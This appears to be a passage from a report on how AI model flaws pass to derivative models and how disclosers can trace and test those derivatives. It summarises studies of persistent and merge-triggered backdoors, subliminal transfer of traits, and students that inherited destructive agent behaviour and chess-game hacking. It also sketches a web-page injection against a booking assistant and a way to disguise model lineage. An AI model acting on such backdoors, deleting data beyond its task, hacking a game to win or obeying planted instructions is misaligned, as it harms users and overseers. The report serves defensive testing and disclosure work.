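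A fine-tuner who hasn't addressed a reported jailbreak should therefore assume that it also works on the fine-tune. The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers made all the fine-tunes themselves, from fairly small and now old models. A large company that retrains a recent model heavily with its own safety data might well remove more jailbreaks.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

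A fine-tune can also be unsafe in a way that its base isn't. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that several other groups have since found the same. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B lost a substantial part of their safety after being fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, though they lost less than models fine-tuned on harmful examples.

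This is odd, because nothing in a mathematics problem teaches a model to help with weapons. Most explanations start from the idea that safety training changes a model only superficially. It may affect mainly the first few words of a reply, or a small share of the parameters, and further training on anything can disturb it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts the internal mechanism that routes harmful requests toward a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports this account with results from models that take spoken input. After fine-tuning, they could still detect that a request was harmful but had stopped refusing it. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings. The choice of data certainly matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless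 examples did more damage if the model represented them internally much as it did harmful ones.

A failure of this kind belongs in the fine-tune's record, because the base model's developer can't reproduce it and has nothing to fix. A tester can usually tell whether fine-tuning created a flaw or the base model already had it by putting the same harmful requests to both models without a jailbreak. If the base model refuses and the fine-tune answers, the fine-tuning has created a new flaw, and the tester should contact whoever did the fine-tuning.

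### Whether hidden backdoors survive further training

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A company that downloads a backdoored base model may hope to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on its own clean data.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors fade as people keep fine-tuning a model. But it also presents a backdoor designed to last, which kept over 99 percent of its effect through a series of fine-tuning tasks on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 percent of the articles correctly,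 compared with 91.68 percent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary performance check would not have detected the backdoor.

Persistence therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the attacker planned for it, which a downstream developer cannot know. To check a particular fine-tune, the developer needs the trigger, which is also the part of the report an attacker would most want.

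### What a distilled student picks up from its teacher

A distilled student can learn traits that are not visible in its teacher's answers, so it may be unsafe even if the developer removes every unsafe answer from the training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 in a series of experiments on what they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student never sees the system prompt or the word "cat", but when asked for its favorite animal, it says "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less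 consistently in open-weight ones. They also found that it depended on the base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models made from the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. In a simplified version, let the base model have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the base model's outputs with respect to its parameters. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base's by approximately Jδ. Suppose the student starts at θ and takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters move by ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of this movement with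 δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or stays where it is. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student that starts from different parameters, because its J is different.

Later tests show that the condition is roughly right but too strict to hold in every case. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small research models whose training histories are public. They trained thousands of students on number sequences under many settings, and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

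| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, but the same size and design | 19% | 0.8 points |
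| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models happens, but the typical effect is small, and Tang and colleagues were looking for any setting in which it occurred. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a single standard procedure and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student named cats 2.0 percent of the time before it was trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and 1.2 percent of the time afterward.

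Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is within one model family. Nief and colleagues argue that it results from training with adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same result, so a developer can't rely on full fine-tuning for protection.

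*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the trait's transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next words or numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students trained on these still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A filter that looks for unsafe words would miss a signal carried by number frequencies.

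### Harmful habits and backdoors in students

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a distilled model can inherit a tendency to take destructive actions. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, acting as an agent with access to tools, to delete files and accounts when less destructive options were available. This teacher model then wrote plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned anything destructive and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

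On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Part of the difference came from the format of the training data, from which students learned to act without investigating first. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first in 6.9 percent of trials. In a second environment, where the tools really ran and the agent could investigate first, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model and 11.2 percent for the control student.

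These averages hide large differences between training runs. Three students produced by the same recipe chose destruction first in 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 percent of trials, so a clean result for one student is little evidence that the next will be clean. The evidence of transfer between families is weak, because the Qwen students averaged 25.5 percent against an unusually high baseline of 16.2 percent, and one of the three was well below the baseline.

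Dang and colleagues had another AI model audit the filtered plans, but it removed only one of 1,200, and transfer was no lower afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure of filtering for broader misalignment, where discarding 15 to 20 percent of the training samples left the student just as misaligned. Testing therefore has to examine the student's behavior and cover more than the teacher's known flaw. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

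Backdoors are harder to pass on, at least when the student sees only text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The teachers refused at least 99 percent of triggered requests, while students trained on their written answers refused at most 3 percent. But when the researchers trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, using ordinary instructions and no examples of the backdoor, the refusal rate reached 85.5 percent in a Gemma student the same size as its teacher and 56.5 percent in a smaller one. This is probably because a backdoor leaves almost no trace in ordinary answers when the trigger is absent, while the full set of probabilities contains much more detail. The choice of trigger also matters, and *Pay Attention to the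 Triggers* (2025) is about backdoors that attackers design to survive distillation.

Dubiński and colleagues passed on part of a backdoor from a teacher model to a student model through number sequences alone. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. They also passed on a tendency to cheat at chess by hacking the game. The student attempted this in 58.3 percent of episodes, up from 10.9 percent before training. In both experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model.

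All this suggests asking anyone who has distilled a flawed model which base the student started from and whether it learned from text or from probabilities. A competitor who distills a hosted model through paid access usually gets text and starts from a different base, so hidden traits are least likely to pass. They are more likely to pass when someone distills a downloaded model into a smaller member of the same family. Visible bad habits can pass whatever the student's base, because it will copy any unsafe answers that nobody removed from its training data.

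### Quantized copies

Quantization involves no new training, so a quantized copy should behave like the original, only slightly worse. This seems about right for jailbreaks, but refusals in general are less predictable. Tan and colleagues' jailbreak prompts succeeded on 57 to 82 percent of requests when they stored the fine-tunes at 4 bits per parameter, and on 62 to 83 percent at the usual 16 bits.

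*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 builds of six small models, where a build is one model stored in one format. In ten builds, the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose. Seven of the ten were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular compression methods. A third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

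In November 2026, Kaya tested fewer models more carefully and found safety changes in both directions (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Kaya gave three models 400 jailbreak prompts each. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was not simply better at recognizing harm. Qwen 2.5 3B became less safe at 4 bits, but only in a different test, where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. Its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

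Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors had an average effect near zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change in behavior, and scaling them up or down scaled the change roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the exact rounding errors, which differ between models and between compression methods, so knowing that a copy uses 4 bits isn't enough to predict even the direction of the change. Kaya also found that Q4_K_M barely changed the behavior of the two models that other 4-bit formats had shifted, which agrees with Kadadekar. But two studies of small models are not enough to declare a format safe.

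Quantizing a model to 8 bits left the overall rates in Kaya's forced-reply test about the same, but changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of individual prompts, some in each direction. A single reported prompt that fails on a quantized copy is therefore weak evidence about whether the copy has the flaw, and testers should instead compare success rates on the original and the copy over a few hundred prompts.

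### Merged models

Less evidence exists on merging, and most of it comes from deliberately built attacks. Averaging the parents' parameters should dilute a flaw that only one parent has. If that parent's parameters include a harmful change δ and have a weight of one half in the merge, only half of δ remains. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which averaging removed backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger, but it also warns that careless merging can spread or amplify flaws.

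An attacker can prepare a model to become unsafe after someone merges it with others. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a planted backdoor worked over 95 percent of the time in merges of two to five models, and the merged models stayed safe when the trigger was absent. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that each refuse harmful requests but stop refusing once merged, so testing every parent model for refusals would not have revealed the flaw.

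Merging can also weaken safety when nobody intends harm. In the backdoor experiment, safety began to deteriorate even without the trigger when more than five models were merged, probably because the safety-related changes interfered with one another. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) argues that merging can bring back weaknesses of the common base that each parent's safety training had suppressed, and reports single attacks that work across a whole family of merges. These findings don't give a good estimate of how often an ordinary hobbyist's merge loses its refusals, but they do mean that clean results for the parents aren't enough to record a merge as unaffected.

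### Wrappers

The model inside a wrapper still has its flaw, so testing a wrapper means checking whether the operator's instructions, tools and filters let a user of the product trigger it.

Dang and colleagues gave the deletion-prone student and the original model the same tasks with different tool menus. When the menu had only one gentle alternative to the destructive tools, the student chose a destructive tool first 82.7 percent of the time and the original model 77.2 percent, so the inherited habit hardly showed. With five gentle alternatives, the rates were 49.9 and 9.2 percent, and with the full menu, 35.5 and 1.2 percent. An operator who offers few tools can therefore make a sound model look almost as dangerous as a flawed one, and the difference may appear only in another operator's product that offers more tools.

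Instructions can block some flaws. When the prompt forbade destruction, the students acted destructively no more than 3 percent of the time in all but one test, where the rate was 14.1 percent. But instructions do much less against someone trying to get around them. When Tan and colleagues added a safety reminder to the instructions of fine-tunes from four base models, the success rate of their jailbreaks fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text made no difference, because their prompts read naturally. Filters that recognize dangerous content can do far better, as Anthropic's new classifier did against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, but a small operator may not have such a filter.

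A system prompt can also hide or reveal a flaw by accident. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt during training. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers. Without a system prompt, the rate was about 13 percent, slightly above the original model's 8.9 percent. Testing only without a system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in products that keep the default one.

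Finally, the wrapper can have flaws of its own. For example, the operator of a travel-booking assistant might let it read hotels' web pages and cancel reservations. If a page contains hidden instructions and the assistant obeys them, a customer may lose a booking. The model by itself has no bookings to cancel, so its developer could test it extensively without seeing this happen. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes current testing for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems around them. All the measurements above come from research set-ups. A commercial operator's prompts and filters are usually invisible from outside, so the only way to find out whether a product is affected is to test the finished product.

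### Inherited flaws and flaws that unrelated models share

A jailbreak that works on both a base model and its fine-tune is not enough to show that the fine-tune inherited the flaw, because the same jailbreak may also work on an unrelated model. Tan and colleagues tried prompts prepared on each of their eight base models against fine-tunes of the other seven, and many of these mismatched pairs had success rates above 60 percent. Attacks on a fine-tune usually worked best when prepared on its own base, but there were exceptions. Prompts prepared on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen 7B's own fine-tune.

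Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested jailbreak transfer more broadly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, producing about two million responses. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represent text internally, by checking whether both place the same harmless prompts close together. Among highly similar pairs, strength on one model was always a good predictor of success on the other. Results for dissimilar pairs varied, and jailbreaks still transferred well between some of them.

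To test whether similarity causes transfer, researchers trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this with three pairs of models from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 7B as the student. The student's internal representations became more like the teacher's, and jailbreaks prepared on the student then worked better on the teacher, even though the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. In disclosure, someone more often finds a jailbreak on the teacher and wants to know whether it works on the students. The experiment didn't measure transfer in that direction, but its results make such transfer likely, even between models with different bases, because similarity works both ways.

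The leading explanation is that jailbreaks exploit how a model represents a prompt, and that related or similarly trained models represent prompts in similar ways. Tan and colleagues found support for this inside the base models. A simple classifier could predict from a Llama 2 model's internal activity alone, with about 75 percent accuracy, whether a jailbreak would carry over to a fine-tune that the classifier had never encountered. Superficial safety training may also help jailbreaks transfer. If several developers train models whose refusals depend on the first few words of a reply, a trick that gets past those words on one model could work on the others even if they share no parameters.

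There is also good evidence that flaws don't always transfer. Prompts prepared on Llama 2 13B succeeded only about 37 percent of the time on fine-tunes of other base models. Tan and colleagues also found a way to reduce inheritance from a model's own base. They rearranged and rescaled a base model's parameters so that it gave exactly the same answers as before, then fine-tuned the altered version. Their attack succeeded on these fine-tunes 18 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 89 percent for ordinary ones. This is surprising, since any prompt that broke the original must also have broken the altered version before fine-tuning. It would be useful to know how well the result holds for jailbreaks that people write by hand.

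The distinction determines whom to warn. If a flaw passes through the weights, the coordinator has to warn the people who run the flawed model's descendants, and needs its lineage to find them. If a flaw arises because developers train their models in similar ways, the coordinator also has to warn the developers of unrelated base models, and then the people who run those models' descendants. For instance, if Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi K2.6 had also worked on a Llama model, a complete list of Kimi's descendants would have left out Meta and everyone who builds on Llama.

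A small experiment can often show whether a derivative inherited a flaw from its base model. The tester sends the same harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak, to the base model, the derivative and one or two unrelated models of similar ability. If the jailbreak works on the base and the derivative but rarely on the unrelated models, the derivative has probably inherited the flaw. If it works on all of them, the cause is probably something the developers' training methods have in common. If the derivative answers the requests without the jailbreak while the base refuses them, the flaw started with the derivative.

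### Likely results and the cheapest adequate tests

The table is for testers who can already reproduce the flaw in the original model and have decided, based on the possible harm, how many attempts to make.

| Derivative | Likely result | Strength of evidence | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on harmless data | Often keeps the base's jailbreaks, and may refuse less in general | Fairly strong, but from small models | Run the reported prompts, and the same requests without the jailbreak, on both models |
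| Fine-tune of a backdoored base | An ordinary backdoor fades, while one built to last survives | Moderate | Compare answers with and without the trigger |
| Student with the same base as its teacher | May pick up hidden traits from filtered data, and backdoors mainly from probabilities | Moderate, with large differences between training runs | Give this particular student ambiguous tasks that cover several traits, and compare it with its base |
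| Student with a different base | Little hidden transfer, but may share jailbreaks | Mixed | Run the reported prompts and a short set of plain harmful requests |
| Quantized copy | Usually keeps jailbreaks, while refusals can shift either way | Moderate, from small models | Compare success rates on the same few hundred prompts for the original and the exact file |
| Merge | Hard to predict, and may lose refusals that every parent had | Weak, mostly from deliberate attacks | Test the merged model itself, including any trigger known for a parent |
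| Wrapper | May block the flaw, expose it or add another | Weak, with no commercial products tested | Run the reported prompts through the finished product, with its own instructions, tools and filters |
| Unrelated model | Sometimes shares the jailbreak, more often if its internal representations are similar | Moderate | Run the reported prompts on one model from each major family |

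## Finding the models and products built on a flawed model

People have to find the models and products built on a flawed model before they can test them. Security teams faced the same task in December 2021, when the Log4j vulnerability turned up in thousands of programs whose owners often didn't know they were running Log4j.

### Log4j

Log4j is free code that Java programs use to log what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a log entry, but the feature did not properly check the lookup requests. An attacker who could get a line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the computer running Log4j download and run the attacker's code.

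On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a private report of a vulnerability in Log4j, with a description, a pointer to the faulty code and a working demonstration, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Apache decided an embargo would be impractical because so many people used Log4j. Its developers also work in public, so anyone could follow the fix from November 29 and see a test version on December 6, before Apache published a warning. On December 9 the engineer told Apache that people were discussing the vulnerability on WeChat, where the Chinese security company BoundaryX had posted a partly redacted screenshot of an attack. The Board thought someone had probably worked out the vulnerability from the test version, but couldn't confirm it. Apache released the fixed version, 2.15.0, on December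 10, earlier than planned, and published the identifier CVE-2021-44228 the same day.

After that fix, researchers reported three more vulnerabilities. The ones reported on December 14 and December 28 let attackers run their own code, and the one reported on December 18 let them crash programs. Each got its own CVE identifier and upgrade, so an organization that followed the advice had to install four versions in under three weeks. A fifth identifier covered the much older Log4j 1.2.

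Many organizations couldn't start upgrading because they didn't know where they used Log4j. Apache had no customer list, and developers had built Log4j into other components, which other developers then built into products. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. CISA worked with vendors and outside researchers to compile a public list of affected products while attacks were under way. The organizations that responded best were generally those that already knew where they used Log4j.

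The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organizations that used software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. None reported having used one to find Log4j, though the lists should have made this easy. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions and missing version numbers, which made the lists hard for software to process.

Google (2021) could estimate how far the Log4j flaw had spread because Java packages declare which other packages they need. By December 16 it had found 35,863 packages that depended on the affected code, more than 8 percent of Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly. The others depended on it through other packages, and in most cases the vulnerable code was five levels down. Google's count fell to a little over 17,000, about 4 percent of the store, after the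 CVE record was changed to make clear that the flaw affected only log4j-core, one of Log4j's two main parts. About half of the packages on the first list had never been affected, and their maintainers had been checking them because of an imprecise record.

Four years later, developers were still downloading the vulnerable versions. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j from Maven Central in 2025, of which about 13 percent, or 40 million, contained the original vulnerability. Sonatype later put the number at 42 million. The company sells tools for finding such components, but it also maintains Maven Central, which gives it the download records. Downloads overstate the number of exposed systems, since an automated process may fetch the same file many times a day. Few identifiers will ever be as well known as CVE-2021-44228, but it was useful only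 to people who knew, or could find out, that they were running Log4j.

Java developers at least had to declare their dependencies for their programs to build, but a model can run without any record of the models it was derived from.

### How uploaders record a model's parents

Most public models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. The uploader can add a base_model tag to name the parent and specify whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose metadata lists its base model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), license and training dataset. Software can read these tags, so finding a model's declared children takes one query, and repeating the query on each child produces the family tree.

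*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this for all 1.86 million models then on the site. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 declared derivatives across five generations. Its direct children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of these 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and the other 128 derivatives all descended from them. If the uploaders of those two had left out the tag, a search starting from IBM's model would have found 16 derivatives and missed 130.

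Tags also have gaps even when people fill them in correctly. A tag names the parent's page but not its version, so if the developer replaces the files, the tag doesn't show which version a fine-tune came from. Tags have no category for distillation either. Someone uploading a student model would normally enter the model it started from, and the teacher model might not appear anywhere.

An uploader who skips the tag may still describe the parent in the text of a model card, which many pages also have. But Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67 percent of models, with a median length of about 240 words. They also found that cards tend to become shorter and more standardized with each generation, so the models furthest from the original usually have the least documentation.

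### How complete the tags are

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a base_model tag, which names the model they were built from. Some of the other 1.35 million weren't built from another model, so the share of missing tags is unknown. Only 7.1 percent declared a training dataset, though every trained model has one.

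Other studies suggest that the records are generally poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites work that found at least one important field missing or wrong for 96 percent of 1.82 million models. That figure covers several fields, so it doesn't show how often the parent model is recorded incorrectly. Among 908,449 models with declared relatives, *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a license risk or a contradictory license label in 55 percent, mostly because of poor metadata. In some families, including Google's Gemma, half of the child models lost their license information in the first step of derivation. Uploaders who don't copy the license may also be careless about recording the parent model.

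Tagging errors add up over several generations. If each uploader independently fills in the tag correctly 90 percent of the time, a five-step line of descent has only a 59 percent chance of being recorded correctly throughout. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that most lines stop after one or two rounds of fine-tuning, but the longest had 40, which at the same rate would have a 1.5 percent chance. The paper also found 26 original models whose family trees were more than 1,000 models wide, so a flaw in any of them would leave a coordinator with a very long list even if every tag were right.

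Software can fill in some missing fields. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no license or no statement of how the uploader had made them. They trained classifiers on the models' other tags and on the settings in each model's configuration file, which the most popular software needs to load a model. This file can show how a derivative was made. For example, a quantized copy often gains settings that describe the quantization. Filling the gaps raised the number of lines of descent in which the method was known from 31,795 to 131,788.

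The classifiers' predictions of how a model was made help a coordinator because fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies inherit flaws differently. But the classifiers don't identify an undeclared parent. A model's configuration file sometimes does so by accident. In an example from Ajibode and colleagues, the file for a model called rockchatbot still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, presumably its parent. If the maker had loaded the parent from a local folder, the file might contain only the folder's name.

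### Bills of materials and signed records

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to cover models, datasets and training details. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX treats a model as a component, to which the publisher can attach a model card and a list of ancestors. SPDX 3.0 describes models and datasets as separate items and records the relationships between them, such as which dataset a model was trained on. Either format can represent a whole chain of models and datasets, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that nothing fills them in automatically.

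Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a generator from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, to produce AI bills of materials in the CycloneDX format for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. Every file had the model's name and a version, but only 39 percent listed datasets and only 10 percent had a safety assessment. Almost all had a description, but all except 211 of those descriptions were placeholders.

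Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. None of the nearly 98,000 files had an entry for intended use, although some of those models must have cards that discuss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. A bigger problem for tracing flaws is that none of the fields they report on is for the base model, so a file could get a full score without naming it.

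People also need a reason to trust what the file contains, so several research systems produce signed records during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, the software environment and a digital fingerprint of the resulting files, then signs the record so that any later change can be detected. Atlas uses protected hardware and a public log to keep similar records for the rest of a model's lifecycle. A fine-tuner who used such a system could prove exactly which copy of the base model they had started from. But the records have to be made during training, so signatures can't recover the history of the millions of models already online, and a person who wants to hide a model's origin won't sign anything.

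### What was built on 16,977 flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what people build with flawed models. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They searched GitHub, the largest public store of code, for each model's exact name and checked whether the projects that mentioned one also published software packages. They also used base_model tags to find related models and searched the code of Spaces, small applications that run on Hugging Face.

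| Where they looked | Flagged models with a match | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Packages from those projects | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly ready-to-run container images |
| Declared fine-tunes | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, 57 had a parent that was also flagged.

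A program that names a flawed model isn't necessarily exposed to the flaw. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated testing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined how 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, used the models. They found no code that checked where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. For 289 of the models, they also compared the flagged problem with the way programs loaded the file. Programs loaded these models in a potentially unsafe way in 554 places, and 553 of those matched the conditions for the problem flagged in that model. In about half of the 553, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection, and in most of the rest the loading function offered none.

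The flaws in this study are unlike jailbreaks. Protect AI's database covers files that run hidden code when loaded, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and backdoors built into a model's structure. The 289 models had only the first two kinds of flaw. A fine-tuner can remove the first kind by saving the model in a safer file format, but a jailbreak depends on the model's parameters, so it survives a change of format. The study is therefore good evidence of how people reuse flawed models, but not of how many derivatives inherit a behavioral flaw.

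The counts by Nguyen and colleagues have errors in both directions. Nobody ran the programs, so some references may be to models that never load, and the flags come from an automated scanner, which makes mistakes. But the search could not find a model someone had copied and renamed, a program that assembles the model's name while running, or anything private. The figure of 419 derivatives comes entirely from declared tags. Nguyen and colleagues consider their totals a likely lower bound, which seems right at least for the derivatives.

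### Testing for an undeclared parent

When the tag is missing, a tester who has both models' files can compare their parameters. If the models have the same shape, a simple measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of parameters point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two models trained separately from random starting points usually score close to 0. Fine-tuning normally changes the parameters only slightly. If it shifts them by 5 percent of their overall size in an unrelated direction, the similarity is still 0.999.

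A high similarity score shows only that the models belong to the same family. Suppose the flaw is in F, a fine-tune of base model B, and the tester wants to know whether model X came from F. Any other fine-tune of B will also look very similar to F, so the tester can subtract the base and compare the changes, X − B and F − B. If X came from F, it should contain most of F's changes, so the two differences will point in roughly the same direction, which they usually won't if X came directly from B.

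*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family tree of more than 500 models from their parameters alone. It relied partly on the distance between models and partly on a statistical pattern in their largest parameters that indicates which of two related models came first. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes extending this kind of inference to every public model, using declared links where they exist and inferred links elsewhere.

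People can also deliberately defeat a simple comparison. For instance, the rearranging and rescaling that Tan and colleagues used against inherited jailbreaks would make a copy look unrelated to its parent. More careful tests use measurements that such a rearrangement doesn't change. Merged models are also hard to trace because they may contain only a fraction of each parent's changes.

If the files are not available, the tester can compare outputs by giving both models the same prompts and counting how often they produce the same next word. The tester does the same with several unrelated models as a control. Agreement well above the control suggests that one model came from the other. In 2025 Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena reported using a test of this kind on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the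 pairs it flagged were actually related.

Those error rates are good enough for checking a particular suspected model but not for searching all of Hugging Face. Suppose a test finds 85 percent of real derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models, and a coordinator runs it on the 1.35 million models without a tag. If 5,000 of them are undeclared derivatives, the test will find 4,250 of these but also flag about 13,500 unrelated models, so fewer than a quarter of the matches will be correct. It makes more sense to first narrow the list by design, size, upload date and any clues in the model's name or configuration file, and then test the models that remain.

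### Distilled models and closed products

Distilled models are harder to trace. If someone distills Kimi K2.6 into a small Llama model, comparing parameters will correctly identify Llama as the parent but won't show that Kimi was involved. Comparing outputs may work better, since the small model has learned to answer as Kimi does. But two models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same public data or because both imitated a third model.

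Models may also be connected through a dataset. A developer can publish a million of a teacher model's answers, and other people can train student models on them without using the teacher themselves. To find those students, a coordinator would have to know which datasets contain the teacher's answers and which models were trained on them, but few developers declare their models' training data.

Outsiders can't examine the files of a closed product, and the operator often doesn't say publicly which model it uses. Outsiders can compare the product's answers with those of likely models, but the operator's instructions and filters change the answers, and a product may use several models. For example, Anthropic's own service passes some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Asking the product which model it runs on doesn't help much, because the operator may have instructed it to give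 the product's name, and models often misidentify themselves.

Unlike Apache, the developer of a hosted model has a record of the accounts that pay to use it. The record identifies direct customers, but not necessarily the companies that buy from them or get the model through a cloud provider. Nobody has an equivalent list for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### One flagged model traced

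The model that Nguyen and colleagues trace most fully, which they call lxyuan/distilbert-student, is a small program that judges whether text is positive or negative. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged its PyTorch file because loading it could run arbitrary code.

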